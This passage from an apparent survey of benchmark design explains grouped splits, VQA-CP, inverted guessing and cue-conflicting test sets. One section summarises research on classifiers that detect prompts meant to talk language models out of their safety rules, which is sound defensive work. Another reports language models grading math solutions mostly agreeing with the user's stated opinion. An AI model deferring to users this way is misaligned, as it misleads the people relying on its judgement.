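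A loose definition of "near-copy" can also produce a giant set. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) looked for near-copies in a benchmark of children's chest X-rays. A coarse image fingerprint flagged about 93% of the test images, because all chest X-rays have much the same layout. A pixel-by-pixel comparison found no near-copies of test images in the training pool at a correlation threshold of 0.98, and at 0.95 only 14 of the 624 test images needed a closer look.

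### Splits by query and by annotator

An early example of grouping comes from text-to-SQL, the task of turning an English question into a database query. Benchmarks used to split pairs of questions and queries at random, so the same query could appear in both training and test sets, with the question phrased differently and other names filled in. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) called this a question split and proposed adding a query split. For the query split, the names in each query were replaced with variables, so that the queries for "what states border Texas" and "what states border Massachusetts" became identical. Each distinct query was then assigned at random to one side of the split, together with all its questions.

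They also built a baseline that could not write a new query at all. It chose a query template from the training set and filled in names from the question. The table compares it with a neural network of the time that could copy words from the question:

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Template baseline, question split | Neural network, question split | Neural network, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
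| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95% | 100% | 4% |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46% | 51% | 32% |
| Scholar (publications) | 4.2 | 52% | 59% | 5% |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57% | 71% | 20% |
| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 0% | 81% | 74% |

The baseline scores 0% on every query split, by construction. It beat the network on Advising's question split, so a high score on that split required no ability to compose a query. The network apparently learned something similar to the baseline, since in 675 of 705 test cases on Advising's query split, its output matched a different query in the dataset, apart from the names. Academic has almost as many queries as questions, so its question and query splits are nearly the same.

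Losing the shortcut explains only part of the fall from 70% to 0%, because composing an unseen query is also harder than recognising a familiar one. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, using the question split to measure robustness to phrasing and the query split to measure performance on new queries. Later benchmarks held out whole databases, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022).

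Items can also be related because the same annotator wrote them. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three crowdsourced datasets in which a few people wrote most of the items. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one of the 84 annotators wrote 24% of the items. Including the writer's identity in BERT's input raised its accuracy by 4.2 points on OpenBookQA and by 1.6 on MNLI. BERT could also often identify the writer from the text, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA.

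Geva and colleagues then held out five sets of five less productive annotators from each dataset and compared the scores with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower all five times, by 12 to 23 points. The differences ranged from −9.5 to +6.5 points on CommonsenseQA and from −4.6 to +2.5 on MNLI. Some test sets were tiny. The 23-point drop comes from about 44 questions and has a standard deviation of 7.8 points, so the consistent drop across the five OpenBookQA sets is better evidence than the size of the largest one.

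### Chest X-rays and the files they came in

Medical benchmarks usually need grouping by patient. *CTSCAN* (2026) reports that scores on a chest CT benchmark dropped sharply once all image slices from the same patient were kept on one side of the split. Vangala and colleagues' X-ray study shows that origins other than the patient matter too.

The benchmark has 5,216 training images, 16 validation images and 624 test images, labelled as normal or pneumonia. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier only on file properties (image dimensions, file size, bytes per pixel, colour mode and JPEG compression settings). In five-fold cross-validation within the training pool, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992 (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so 0.5 is chance). When trained on the whole pool and tested on the official test set, it scored 0.496. The two classes in the training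 pool had evidently been stored or processed differently, and that difference did not carry over to the test set.

To find out whether the two sets differ in the images themselves, they used a partition classifier, which predicts which part of a benchmark an item belongs to. The procedure is short:

1. Discard the diagnosis and label each image "training pool" or "official test".
2. Turn each image into a list of numeric features with a pretrained network (here ResNet-50, left unchanged).
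3. Train a logistic regression to predict the part, and score every image with a model that did not train on it.
4. Repeat with shuffled labels as a control.

The score is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test image ranks above a randomly chosen training image. A score of 0.5 means that the parts look alike. The score was 0.697, against 0.503 with shuffled labels. It was 0.898 among normal X-rays alone and 0.664 among pneumonia X-rays. This difference matters because a shift can change the link between a cue and the label only if it affects the classes differently. The released metadata do not show where the shift came from.

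A partition classifier can show that two parts differ, but not whether a shortcut has stopped working. The file-only classifier tests that for one set of cues. A partition AUC near 0.5 suggests that the split behaves like a random one. Vangala and colleagues made their own validation set by holding out patients from the training pool, and the partition classifier could barely distinguish it from the remaining training images (AUC 0.542). Grouping by patient kept each patient on one side of the split, but it probably left the file cue intact, because that cue depends on how the files were made rather than on the patient.

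This is also why pooling all the images and splitting them again at random, as some published studies have done, would be a mistake. After exact duplicates are removed, about 89% of the images come from the training pool, so a random test set would consist mostly of images whose file properties reveal the diagnosis. The new training set would also contain plenty of similar files to learn from. Even if the file-only classifier stayed at chance on the other 11%, it would score roughly 0.94.

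Vangala and colleagues cite two earlier studies that pooled the images and reported accuracies of 0.937 and 0.988. Their own highest-ranking network, ViT-B/16, had an accuracy of 0.858 on the official test set. The models and training methods also differed, so the gap is not a measure of the shortcut's effect. The file-only result also does not prove that image networks use file cues. ViT-B/16 reached an AUC of 0.974 on the official test set, where those cues fail, so it must have learned a good deal about the X-rays themselves.

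### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers often build a benchmark by combining existing datasets, in which case each dataset counts as an origin. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, they train on all the datasets but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each dataset has been left out once.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies this to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to talk a language model out of its safety rules. The benchmark combines 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Two of these datasets use the same system prompt and have the same goal, extracting a password, so Fomin linked them by merging them into one. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so knowing which of these eleven a prompt came from is enough to label it.

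The classifiers read a language model's internal activations. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation mixes prompts from every dataset into both sides, and leave-one-dataset-out does not:

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
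| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of the three figures must be slightly off.)

A separate classifier identified the source dataset for 96.6% of the prompts using features extracted from Llama's activations, and for 89.1% using the raw activations. The information a shortcut would need is therefore easily available, but this does not show how much of the gap comes from using it. A held-out dataset can also contain kinds of attack that are absent from the training data.

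On five datasets that contain both labels, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was held out, so the single-label datasets do not account for the whole gap. Fomin found that accuracy on jayavibhav, one of the five, fell from 94.5% on its official test set to 69.1% under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. On safeguard, another of the five, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

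Leave-one-dataset-out has some technical drawbacks. A dataset with a single label has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets. Those scores come from 17 separately trained classifiers, and some of the drop may only reflect differences in their scales. An audit also found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless. Holding out one dataset leaves copies of its duplicated prompts in training, which, if anything, makes the held-out score too high. Step 2 of the linking procedure would have caught these duplicates.

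The size of the held-out group also matters. Fomin's benchmark includes two lists of plainly harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. Accuracy on them averaged 71.1% when each was held out alone, but 44.6% when both were held out together. For jailbreaks, the same change lowered accuracy by only one point. A designer has to decide whether the claim is about new collections of a familiar kind of attack or about new kinds of attack. Dhar and colleagues found disagreements like this throughout four decades of evaluation research and concluded that the right split depends on the purpose.

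### Habits that cross every group

Keeping related items together does not remove every shortcut. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) placed each Wikipedia page used to write claims in exactly one part of the benchmark, which stops a model from reusing what it learned about a page's subject. But give-away phrases such as "did not" still appear across the parts, because they come from the writers' habits and the same team wrote about pages in every part.

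Splitting by annotator would probably not have helped much either. In trials, Thorne and colleagues noticed that most annotators had difficulty negating a claim except by adding "not". They supplied more examples and made the interface highlight the word, but the cue remained. Splitting by annotator keeps each person's quirks on one side, but a habit that most annotators share will appear on both sides however they are divided. MNLI fits this pattern, since holding out its annotators made little consistent difference even though the dataset has well-known cues. A small gap in scores between a random split and a grouped one therefore does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts.

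Keeping related items together removes some shortcuts but can leave others. *PEDANTIC* (Knappich, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) contains 14,536 patent claims, each labelled by whether the examiner rejected it as unclear. The acceptable claims come from applications with no such rejection, so all of an application's claims in the benchmark have the same label. With a random split, a model could get a test claim's label by recognising its application from the training data. *PEDANTIC* prevents this by keeping all of an application's claims in the same part. Even so, a simple classifier based on surface features such as length, readability and trigger words got 57.2% of the test claims right, compared with 50.9% for random guessing. Some of that advantage may be legitimate, since a longer claim has more places where it can be unclear.

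Some datasets cannot be split by source. In Verma's fake-news corpus, every real article comes from one news agency, so any test set with real articles shares a publisher with the training set. Verma split by topic instead, with political news mainly in training and world news in the test. A simple classifier's average precision, which measures how well it ranks fake articles above real ones, fell from 0.9995 on a random split to 0.9475 on the topic split. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did better than the simple classifier on the random split but dropped 12.9 points on the topic split.

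The classifiers could still use the agency's house style on the topic-split test set. When Verma tested them on LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims, their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57. This is a harsh test because LIAR's claims are so unlike news articles, but it is the only one of the three tests in which the agency's style could not help the classifiers.

### What grouping costs

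Whole groups are harder to balance than single items, so the label shares often change, and some measures are very sensitive to those shares. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of fake articles and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. Its F1 is 0.95 if half of the articles are fake, but 0.79 if a tenth are. In Verma's topic split, the simple classifier's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Verma then discarded real articles from the test set at random until the label shares matched the original ones, and F1 rose to 0.9427, so the label shares accounted for about three-quarters of the drop. A designer can avoid this by reporting a measure such as AUC, or by rebalancing the test set as Verma did. The problem hardly arises when there are many small groups. PEDANTIC, for example, has 3,710 applications with about four claims each, and the share of unclear claims is within half a percentage point of 50% in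 every part.

Grouping also makes it obvious how little independent evidence a test set contains. If a model's successes on items from the same group are correlated, the variance of its average score grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. A test set of 1,000 images from 20 patients has m = 50. With ρ = 0.1 the factor is 5.9, so for judging performance on new patients the 1,000 images are worth about 170 independent ones. A random split of the same images has this problem too, but it is harder to notice.

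Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Fold*, used a benchmark for recognising facial muscle movements on video. They divided the people in it into three folds, keeping each person in one fold, and did this four times with different random assignments. The share of frames that show a given movement varied by up to 0.12 between folds. F1 also varied, with an average 95% margin of ±0.065, which is larger than the 0.041 gap between the best and worst published methods they list. The comparison is a little unfair, because the margin is for one movement on one fold, while published scores average over twelve movements and several folds, which should make them steadier. AUC varied about half as much as F1. Hinduja and colleagues prefer leave-one-dataset-out, which involves no random assignment of people, but with five datasets it yields only five results.

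With even fewer groups, a grouped test measures only how well a model transfers between those particular groups. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) examined datasets for predicting students' results, one of which covers only two schools. With a random split, a model explained 24% of the variation in grades (an R² of 0.242). When trained on one school and tested on the other, it did worse than predicting the average grade for everyone (an R² of −0.097). With only two schools, we can't tell whether the model relied on school-specific cues or the schools are just very different.

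Held-out groups may also be harder for reasons unrelated to cues. Geva and colleagues tested for this with the five most productive annotators of each dataset. They held out one annotator's items, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training set, removing other items to keep its size constant. If the annotator's questions were merely difficult, training on a few of them should not help much. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all of these annotators. On MNLI it barely changed, which suggests that MNLI's annotators differ mostly in how difficult their items are. However, the test cannot separate the effect of an annotator's phrasing from that of their favourite subjects, since the added examples would make a model familiar with both.

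## Changing which answers go with a cue between training and test

If most writers share a habit, the cue it produces appears in every group of items, but a designer who knows the cue can assign items to training or test by cue and label together. The best-known benchmark of this kind is VQA-CP ("visual question answering under changing priors"). In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made it by re-splitting VQA, a collection of questions about photographs.

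In VQA, the cue is the opening words of the question. Models of the time overwhelmingly answered "2" to "how many" questions and "white" to "what color is" questions, whatever the image showed. Version 2 of VQA pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. This weakened the cue, but it still favored the same answers in training and test. VQA-CP exists for both versions of VQA.

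### The splitting procedure

Agrawal and colleagues pooled VQA's training and validation sets, because the answers to its test set are not public. They then split the pool as follows:

1. Put all questions with the same opening and the same correct answer into one group. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go together if both answers are "white". There are 65 openings.
2. Take the next group that has no place yet and put it in the test set.
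3. List the words that occur in the test groups' openings and answers but not in those of any training group.
4. Among the unplaced groups, find the one that contains the most words on this list, and put it in the training set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the test set holds about a third of the questions. Put everything that remains in the training set.

Steps 3 and 4 are greedy, meaning that each choice covers as many missing words as possible without planning ahead. They are meant to ensure that the test rarely requires a word that did not appear in training. In version 2, the training questions contain 99% of the distinct words in the test questions, excluding words like "is" and "the". The 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.7% of the test answers.

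Here is the procedure on seven groups, with invented sizes:

| Group | Opening | Answer | Questions | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | what sport is | baseball | 60 | test, round 1 |
| B | what sport is | tennis | 90 | training, round 1 |
| C | what color is the | red | 80 | test, round 2 |
| D | what color is the | white | 90 | training, at the end |
| E | what color is the | black | 60 | training, at the end |
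| F | what is the color of the | red | 20 | training, round 2 |
| G | what | baseball | 20 | training, at the end |

In round 1, group A goes to the test set, so the training set lacks "what", "sport", "is" and "baseball". Group B contains three of these words, more than any other group, so it goes to training, which leaves only "baseball" missing.

Group B is already assigned, so round 2 starts with group C, which goes to the test set. The missing words are "baseball", "color", "the" and "red". Groups D and E each contain two of them, but F contains three, so F goes to training. The test set now has 140 of the 420 questions, a third of the total, and the procedure stops. D, E and G join the training set, and G contains the last missing word, "baseball".

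The real version 2 is much like this. For "what sport" questions, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test. For "what color" questions, "white" and "black" are common in training, while "red" is the most common answer in the test. The probability of assigning an item to the test, P(S = test | opening, answer), is 1 for some groups and 0 for the others, which is the most extreme shift possible.

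The procedure moves questions without regard to their images. Version 2 of VQA-CP has about 121,000 images in training and 98,000 in the test, but the two VQA sets it was built from have only about 123,000 between them. Nearly every test image therefore also appears in training, with other questions. Version 2 also contains pairs of similar images that share a question. Because their answers usually differ, the procedure can put one member of a pair in training and the other in the test. For example, a model may be trained on a question with the answer "white" and tested on the same question with a similar image and the answer "red".

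### How far the scores fell

Agrawal and colleagues trained existing models on the original splits and again on the new ones. One of them, SAN (Stacked Attention Networks), uses the question to pick out regions of the image. Another, NMN (Neural Module Networks), assembles a network from small modules to suit each question. A third, MCB, had won the VQA competition in 2016.

| Model | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
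|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening | 35.13 | 8.39 | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Network that sees only the question | 48.23 | 20.16 | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| NMN | 54.83 | 29.64 | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| SAN | 55.86 | 26.88 | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| MCB | 60.97 | 34.39 | 59.71 | 36.33 |

The rule in the top row should score zero on VQA-CP, because no question opening keeps the same answer in both training and test. But it scores about 8%, because ten people answered each question and VQA gives credit for any answer that some of them gave.

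SAN lost more than half of its score. On version 2, SAN and the network that sees only the question both fell by 27.1 points, so SAN was 9.0 points ahead on both splits. This suggests that SAN lost the points it had gained by guessing from the question and kept any it had gained from the images.

The split also changed which model looked better. On version 1, SAN beat NMN by 1.0 point with the original split but trailed it by 2.8 points on VQA-CP. The order also reversed on version 2, where SAN had led by only 0.4 points with the original split.

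Part of the drop probably comes from having to combine familiar parts in a new way, as with unseen text-to-SQL queries, rather than from shortcuts. A model trained on the seven groups above can learn from group G what baseball looks like, but in its training data "baseball" is never the answer to a "what sport is" question.

Agrawal and colleagues also proposed a model, GVQA, which separates recognising what is in the image from working out what kind of answer the question calls for. It scored 31.30 on VQA-CP v2, 6.3 points more than SAN, but on the ordinary VQA v2 it scored 3.8 points less than SAN. To check whether the lead depended on which groups landed in the test set, they made four more splits with different random seeds. GVQA beat SAN on all four, by 7.1 points on average. But nearly all of its lead on VQA-CP v2 came from yes/no questions, where it scored 57.99 and SAN scored 38.35.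 On questions that call for neither yes, no nor a number, which VQA labels "other", the two models were 0.4 points apart.

### Guessing the opposite

Over the next two years, the best overall score on VQA-CP v2 rose from 31 to 52. Teney and colleagues then pointed out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that a method can gain most of this increase without getting any better at using images. When whole groups of questions move between training and test, the answer frequencies for a given question opening are roughly inverted, so answers that are common in training become rare in the test and vice versa.

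They demonstrated this with a program that guesses at random:

1. For each opening, count how often each answer occurs in the training set.
2. Drop the very rare answers, replace each remaining count with 1 divided by the count, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. For each test question, find its opening and draw an answer at random with these probabilities.

Suppose that a question opening has 90 "no" answers and 10 "yes" answers in training. (A few opposite answers remain in both training and test, at least partly because annotators disagreed.) The inverted weights are 1/90 for "no" and 1/10 for "yes", so the program answers "yes" nine times out of ten. If 90% of the test answers are "yes", the program is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. On new questions with the training set's proportions, it would be right in only 18%.

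Teney and colleagues compared this program with ordinary random guessing and with three versions of a standard neural network. They held back 8,000 of VQA-CP's training questions to test each method when the answers that go with a cue have not changed. The last column gives the score after retraining on VQA v2.

| Method | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Held-back, yes/no | Held-back, number | Retrained on VQA v2, yes/no |
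|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses from training frequencies | 25.87 | 9.27 | 70.10 | 32.79 | 65.55 |
| Random guesses from inverted frequencies | 83.25 | 49.30 | 55.36 | 11.12 | 64.11 |
| Standard network | 42.98 | 12.18 | 79.45 | 49.59 | 77.66 |
| Standard network, first choice struck out | 82.44 | 27.63 | 44.12 | 25.00 | 48.22 |
| Standard network, trained with a strong penalty | 83.89 | 41.60 | 64.22 | 34.40 | 76.53 |

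Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no questions, where the best published score was 72.78, and on number questions, where it was 31.12. It scored 0.02 on "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work. Its overall score of 31.81 was still slightly above GVQA's.

On the held-back questions, the inverted guesser's number score fell to 11.12. Its yes/no score fell less than the 18% in the example would suggest, probably because VQA can count both "yes" and "no" as correct on a disputed question. An answer earns full credit if three of the ten annotators gave it.

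The published methods did not guess at random, but many had a training penalty that could push a model in the same direction. In the simple example in the table, the network also sees each training question with a random image from elsewhere in the dataset, and is penalized if it still gives the right answer. A strong penalty teaches it to avoid whatever answer the question suggests. Its overall test score rose from 38.82 to 55.37, above the best published result, while its score on held-back questions fell from 64.73 to 54.24. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set and could arrive at such a setting without intending to.

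### Why retraining hid the loss

Most researchers checked that their methods still worked when the answers that go with a cue had not changed. They usually did this by retraining the model on VQA v2 and testing it there, to compare its score with other models' scores. But this tests a second copy of the model, trained on different data.

The choice of dataset matters because the pairs in VQA v2 make "yes" and "no" about equally common, so inverting their frequencies changes little. The inverted and ordinary guessers scored almost the same on yes/no questions after retraining, at 64.11 and 65.55. The network with the strong penalty lost 15.2 points on held-back yes/no questions, but only 1.1 points after retraining on VQA v2.

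Teney and colleagues recommend scoring the same trained model on both the test set and the held-back questions, and judging methods by the "other" questions, which are much harder to game. When they trained the network on those questions alone, a moderate penalty raised its test score from 45.96 to 47.95 and lowered its held-back score from 59.14 to 56.89. This gain is far smaller and more believable than the one on yes/no questions.

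Researchers still use VQA-CP, and the pattern persists. In *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, Zhao and Jiang (2026) raised a standard network's overall score from 39.77 to 61.94. Its score rose from 42.65 to 89.19 on yes/no questions, from 12.21 to 52.63 on number questions, and from 45.82 to 50.21 on "other" questions. Working back from these figures, "other" questions make up about 56% of the test set but contributed only 2.4 points of the 22.2-point gain. Using the untreated network for "other" questions and the inverted guesser for the rest would have scored about 57.

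When Zhao and Jiang applied the new method to LXMERT, a network pretrained on images and text, the score on "other" questions rose from 48.16 to 62.76, which inversion would not explain. They also report that their method lowered the standard network's score after retraining on VQA v2 from 63.48 to 58.05, and they point out that many papers omit this score.

A good score after retraining on VQA v2 would not rule out inversion either. The model in *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (Peng and Wei, 2025) scored 62.86 on VQA-CP, again mostly through yes/no and number questions. After retraining on VQA v2, it scored 65.54, better than the standard network. But the inverted guesser also lost almost no accuracy when retrained, so only a test on held-back VQA-CP training questions could rule out inversion.

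### One trained model, three test sets

The remedy in some recent work is to score one trained model on three test sets: a matched set, in which the cue goes with the label as it did in training, a balanced set and a reversed set. With two labels and a cue that is right for 95% of the training items, three simple strategies would score as follows:

| Strategy | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
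| Follow the cue | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Say the opposite of what the cue suggests | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Ignore the cue and get 80% of items right | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A model that inverts the cue is right only when the cue is wrong, which is one item in twenty in the matched set. It would score higher than a model that does the task if both were tested only on the reversed set. The balanced set alone does not distinguish a model that follows the cue from one that inverts it.

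Matton and colleagues used all three sets in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. Besides the biographies with gender as the cue, they had language models grade 2,600 solutions to mathematics problems, half of them correct. The cue was a sentence at the end with the user's opinion: that the solution is correct, that it is incorrect, or that the user is unsure. The three sets contain the same solutions, and only the added sentences change:

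| Test set | Incorrect solutions: user says correct / incorrect / unsure | Correct solutions: user says correct / incorrect / unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 33 / 1,235 / 32 | 618 / 65 / 617 |
| Balanced | 325 / 650 / 325 | 325 / 650 / 325 |
| Reversed | 618 / 65 / 617 | 33 / 1,235 / 32 |

The balanced set keeps each opinion's overall frequency the same as in the other two sets, rather than using all opinions equally often, so that only the pairing of opinions with labels changes.

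Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six open-weight language models on data in which the cue had the matched proportions. They then compared ways of removing the shortcut without further training. For the biographies, the average AUCs of models that had learned to predict the text as well as the occupation were:

| Method | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
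| Correction estimated from biographies that do not mention work | 0.804 | 0.886 | 0.933 |
| Correction estimated from the test items themselves | 0.652 | 0.890 | 0.550 |
| Weighted average over a male and a female version of each biography | 0.921 | 0.924 | 0.930 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data instead | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

Without a correction, the models ranked the occupations almost perfectly when gender was paired with them in the usual way, and much worse than chance when it was not.

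Matton and colleagues made the correction in the second row by giving the models short biographies of men and women that say nothing about their work. They then divided each prediction on a real biography by the average prediction for that gender. This scored best on the reversed set of the methods that need no retraining. But it scored worse on the matched set than on the reversed set, so the correction had gone too far and biased the models against the usual link between gender and occupation.

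The correction in the third row uses log-probabilities. It subtracts the average prediction for women in the test set from the prediction for each woman, and does the same for men. This is reasonable if gender and occupation are unrelated in the test set, and the method did well on the balanced set. In the matched set, nearly all the women are paralegals, so the average for women mostly reflects their real occupation, and subtracting it removes useful information. The same problem occurs in the reversed set, where most of the women are attorneys, but a designer who had only the balanced set would have missed it.

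A model that ignores gender can have a matched score below 0.988 without having failed, because the 0.988 comes partly from using gender as a cue. Over-correction shows up as a matched score below the same model's balanced score.

The sets are also useful for models that had no special training on the cue. When the same six models graded the mathematics solutions without fine-tuning, they mostly agreed with the user, so their average AUC was 0.948 when the user's opinion was usually right, 0.549 when it was uninformative and 0.113 when it was usually wrong.

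### A medical benchmark without a matched set

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, built a similar benchmark from existing image collections. One task is to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on CheXpert chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue. They selected training images so that 95% had the usual combination of sex and diagnosis, while each sex and each diagnosis still made up about half of the set. Another task is to detect drusen (small deposits under the retina) on eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the cue.

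They tested each model on the collection's original test set, a balanced set and a reversed set. The AUCs, in percent, were:

| Method | X-rays: original / balanced / reversed | Eye scans: original / balanced / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79 / 79 / 46 | 99 / 92 / 74 |
| Repeating the rare combinations in training | 88 / 88 / 84 | 99 / 96 / 90 |
| The same, plus keeping the model's features for cue and diagnosis independent | 88 / 88 / 85 | 99 / 99 / 98 |

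Repeating rare training images alone removed most of the damage on the X-rays. Adding the independence penalty made hardly any difference there, but it raised the reversed score on the eye scans from 90 to 98. The score of 74 for ordinary training on the eye scans is rough, with a standard deviation of 15 points across five training runs.

The original test sets lack the 95% link that Müller and Berens created in the training data, so they are not matched sets. None of the original eye scans has the filter. The benchmark therefore does not show how high a model relying on the shortcut would have scored on a random split of the training data. It can still reveal over-correction, because a model that predicts the opposite of what the cue suggests does better on the reversed set than on the balanced one, which none of the methods clearly did.

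### How strong to make the cue, and what the sets cost

The results depend heavily on how closely the cue follows the label in training. In a third task, classifying handwritten digits with the thickness of the writing as the cue, Müller and Berens found no substantial benefit from any method until the cue matched the label in more than 85% of the training images. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points on the reversed set. Matton and colleagues found a similar effect with the biographies. The AUC of uncorrected models on the reversed set fell from 0.878 when gender matched the occupation in 75% of cases to 0.271 when it matched in 95%. The reversed set changes along with the training set, so the fall can't be attributed to the training set alone. A method that shows no benefit with a weak cue may have had little to correct. Teney and colleagues suggest providing several splits, from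 no shift to an extreme one.

Filling the rare combinations can require a lot of rewritten text. Only 48 of the 291 paralegal biographies in the test pool are about men, and the reversed set needs 276. A language model therefore has to rewrite at least 228 paralegal biographies of women to be about men, and as many attorney biographies of men to be about women. About 78% of the reversed set is rewritten, compared with 11% of the matched set, so clumsy rewriting could lower the reversed scores for reasons unrelated to gender. The effect seems to be small, because models fine-tuned on balanced data scored only 0.020 lower on the reversed set than on the matched one. The mathematics task avoids the problem because its cue can be changed by editing one added sentence.

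The designer of each of these sets has to know the cue, and the set tests only for that cue. Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to a different shortcut once a method has removed the one under study.

With many current models, the benchmark designer also has no control over the training data and cannot set the strength of the cue, but can still report results separately for items that agree with the cue and items that conflict with it. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) does this for images that agree or conflict with what a model learned to expect in training. Giving Qwen3-VL 235B a few worked examples raised its accuracy on the conflicting images by 27.2% and left its accuracy on the others nearly unchanged. If the examples had only taught the model to say the opposite of what it expected, its accuracy on the agreeing images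 would have fallen.

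## Testing on rare and cue-conflicting cases

VQA-CP reverses the link between cue and answer so completely that a model can score well by guessing the opposite. A designer can instead keep the skewed training data, pick out the items in an ordinary test set where the usual answer is wrong, and report accuracy on these rare cases separately from the common ones. A model that guesses the opposite would then score very low on the common cases.

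### Answers that are rare in their context

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, did this with GQA, a collection of questions that a program generated from annotated photographs. They built their benchmark, GQA-OOD, in three steps:

1. Group the evaluation questions by context, meaning the type of question and the things it is about. Questions about the colour of roses and of violets go into different groups, so "red" can be common in one and rare in the other.
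2. Measure how evenly the answers in each group are spread, using normalised entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d. Here pᵢ is the share of answer i and d is the number of different answers. The result is 1 if all answers are equally common and approaches 0 if one answer dominates. Keep only the groups below 0.9.
3. In each remaining group, call an answer rare if its count is at most 1.2 times the average count per answer. All other answers are common.

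For example, a group of 100 questions might have five different answers, which occur 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 times. The entropy is 1.156 and log 5 is 1.609, so the normalised entropy is 0.72 and the group is kept. The average count is 20 and the cutoff is 24, so only the first answer counts as common. A model that always gives this answer gets 60% of the whole group right, but 100% of the questions with common answers and none of those with rare answers.

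The term "rare" is used loosely here, since it covers the second answer, which has exactly the share it would have if all five were equally frequent. Reducing the multiplier from 1.2 to 0.5 would lower the cutoff to 10 and leave 20 rare questions instead of 40.

GQA-OOD's test set has 1,733 common and 1,063 rare questions. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
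| Most frequent training answer for the question group | 24.1 | 17.8 |
| Network that sees only the question | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| UpDn, also called BUTD (a network that attends to detected objects) | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 |

The rule in the top row still gets 17.8% of rare questions right, partly because it uses training frequencies for broader groups than the ones that define rarity. The groups that define rarity are also small, with about six test questions each, so an answer can be rare in a test group by chance.

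To check that shortcuts affect accuracy on rare answers, Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDn on GQA's balanced training set and on similarly sized subsets of the raw, more skewed data. Overall accuracy was similar, at 60.7% with the balanced data and 59.8% with the raw data. Accuracy on rare answers fell more, from 45.4% to 41.9% under the loosest of three cutoffs for rarity and from 24.6% to 18.3% under the strictest.

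They also tried three debiasing methods developed for VQA-CP. All three lowered UpDn's accuracy on rare answers, from 42.1% to between 30.8% and 35.7%. Accuracy on common answers fell by more, so the gap between common and rare answers narrowed, in one case from 7.0 points to 3.7, which would look like progress if only the gap were reported.

### Nine kinds of cue

GQA-OOD defines rarity within one kind of context. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built VQA-VS to test several kinds of cue at once. They pooled the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and assigned 70% at random to training, 5% to validation and 25% to the test. They then labelled each question with nine cues:

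- its opening words
- a keyword from the rest of the question
- a pair of keywords
- a key object in the image
- a pair of key objects
- four combinations of opening, keyword and object

For "What color is the banana?", the opening is "what color" and the keyword is "banana". The keyword is the word w with the highest mutual information with the correct answer a:

log( f(w, a) · K / ( f(w) · f(a) ) )

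where f counts the questions that contain the word, the answer or both, and K is the total number of questions. For any one question the answer is fixed, so this amounts to choosing the word with the highest p(a|w). That favours words that occur only once or twice, as it did in the phrase counts for FEVER. Si and colleagues concede that their automatic labels contain more errors than human ones would.

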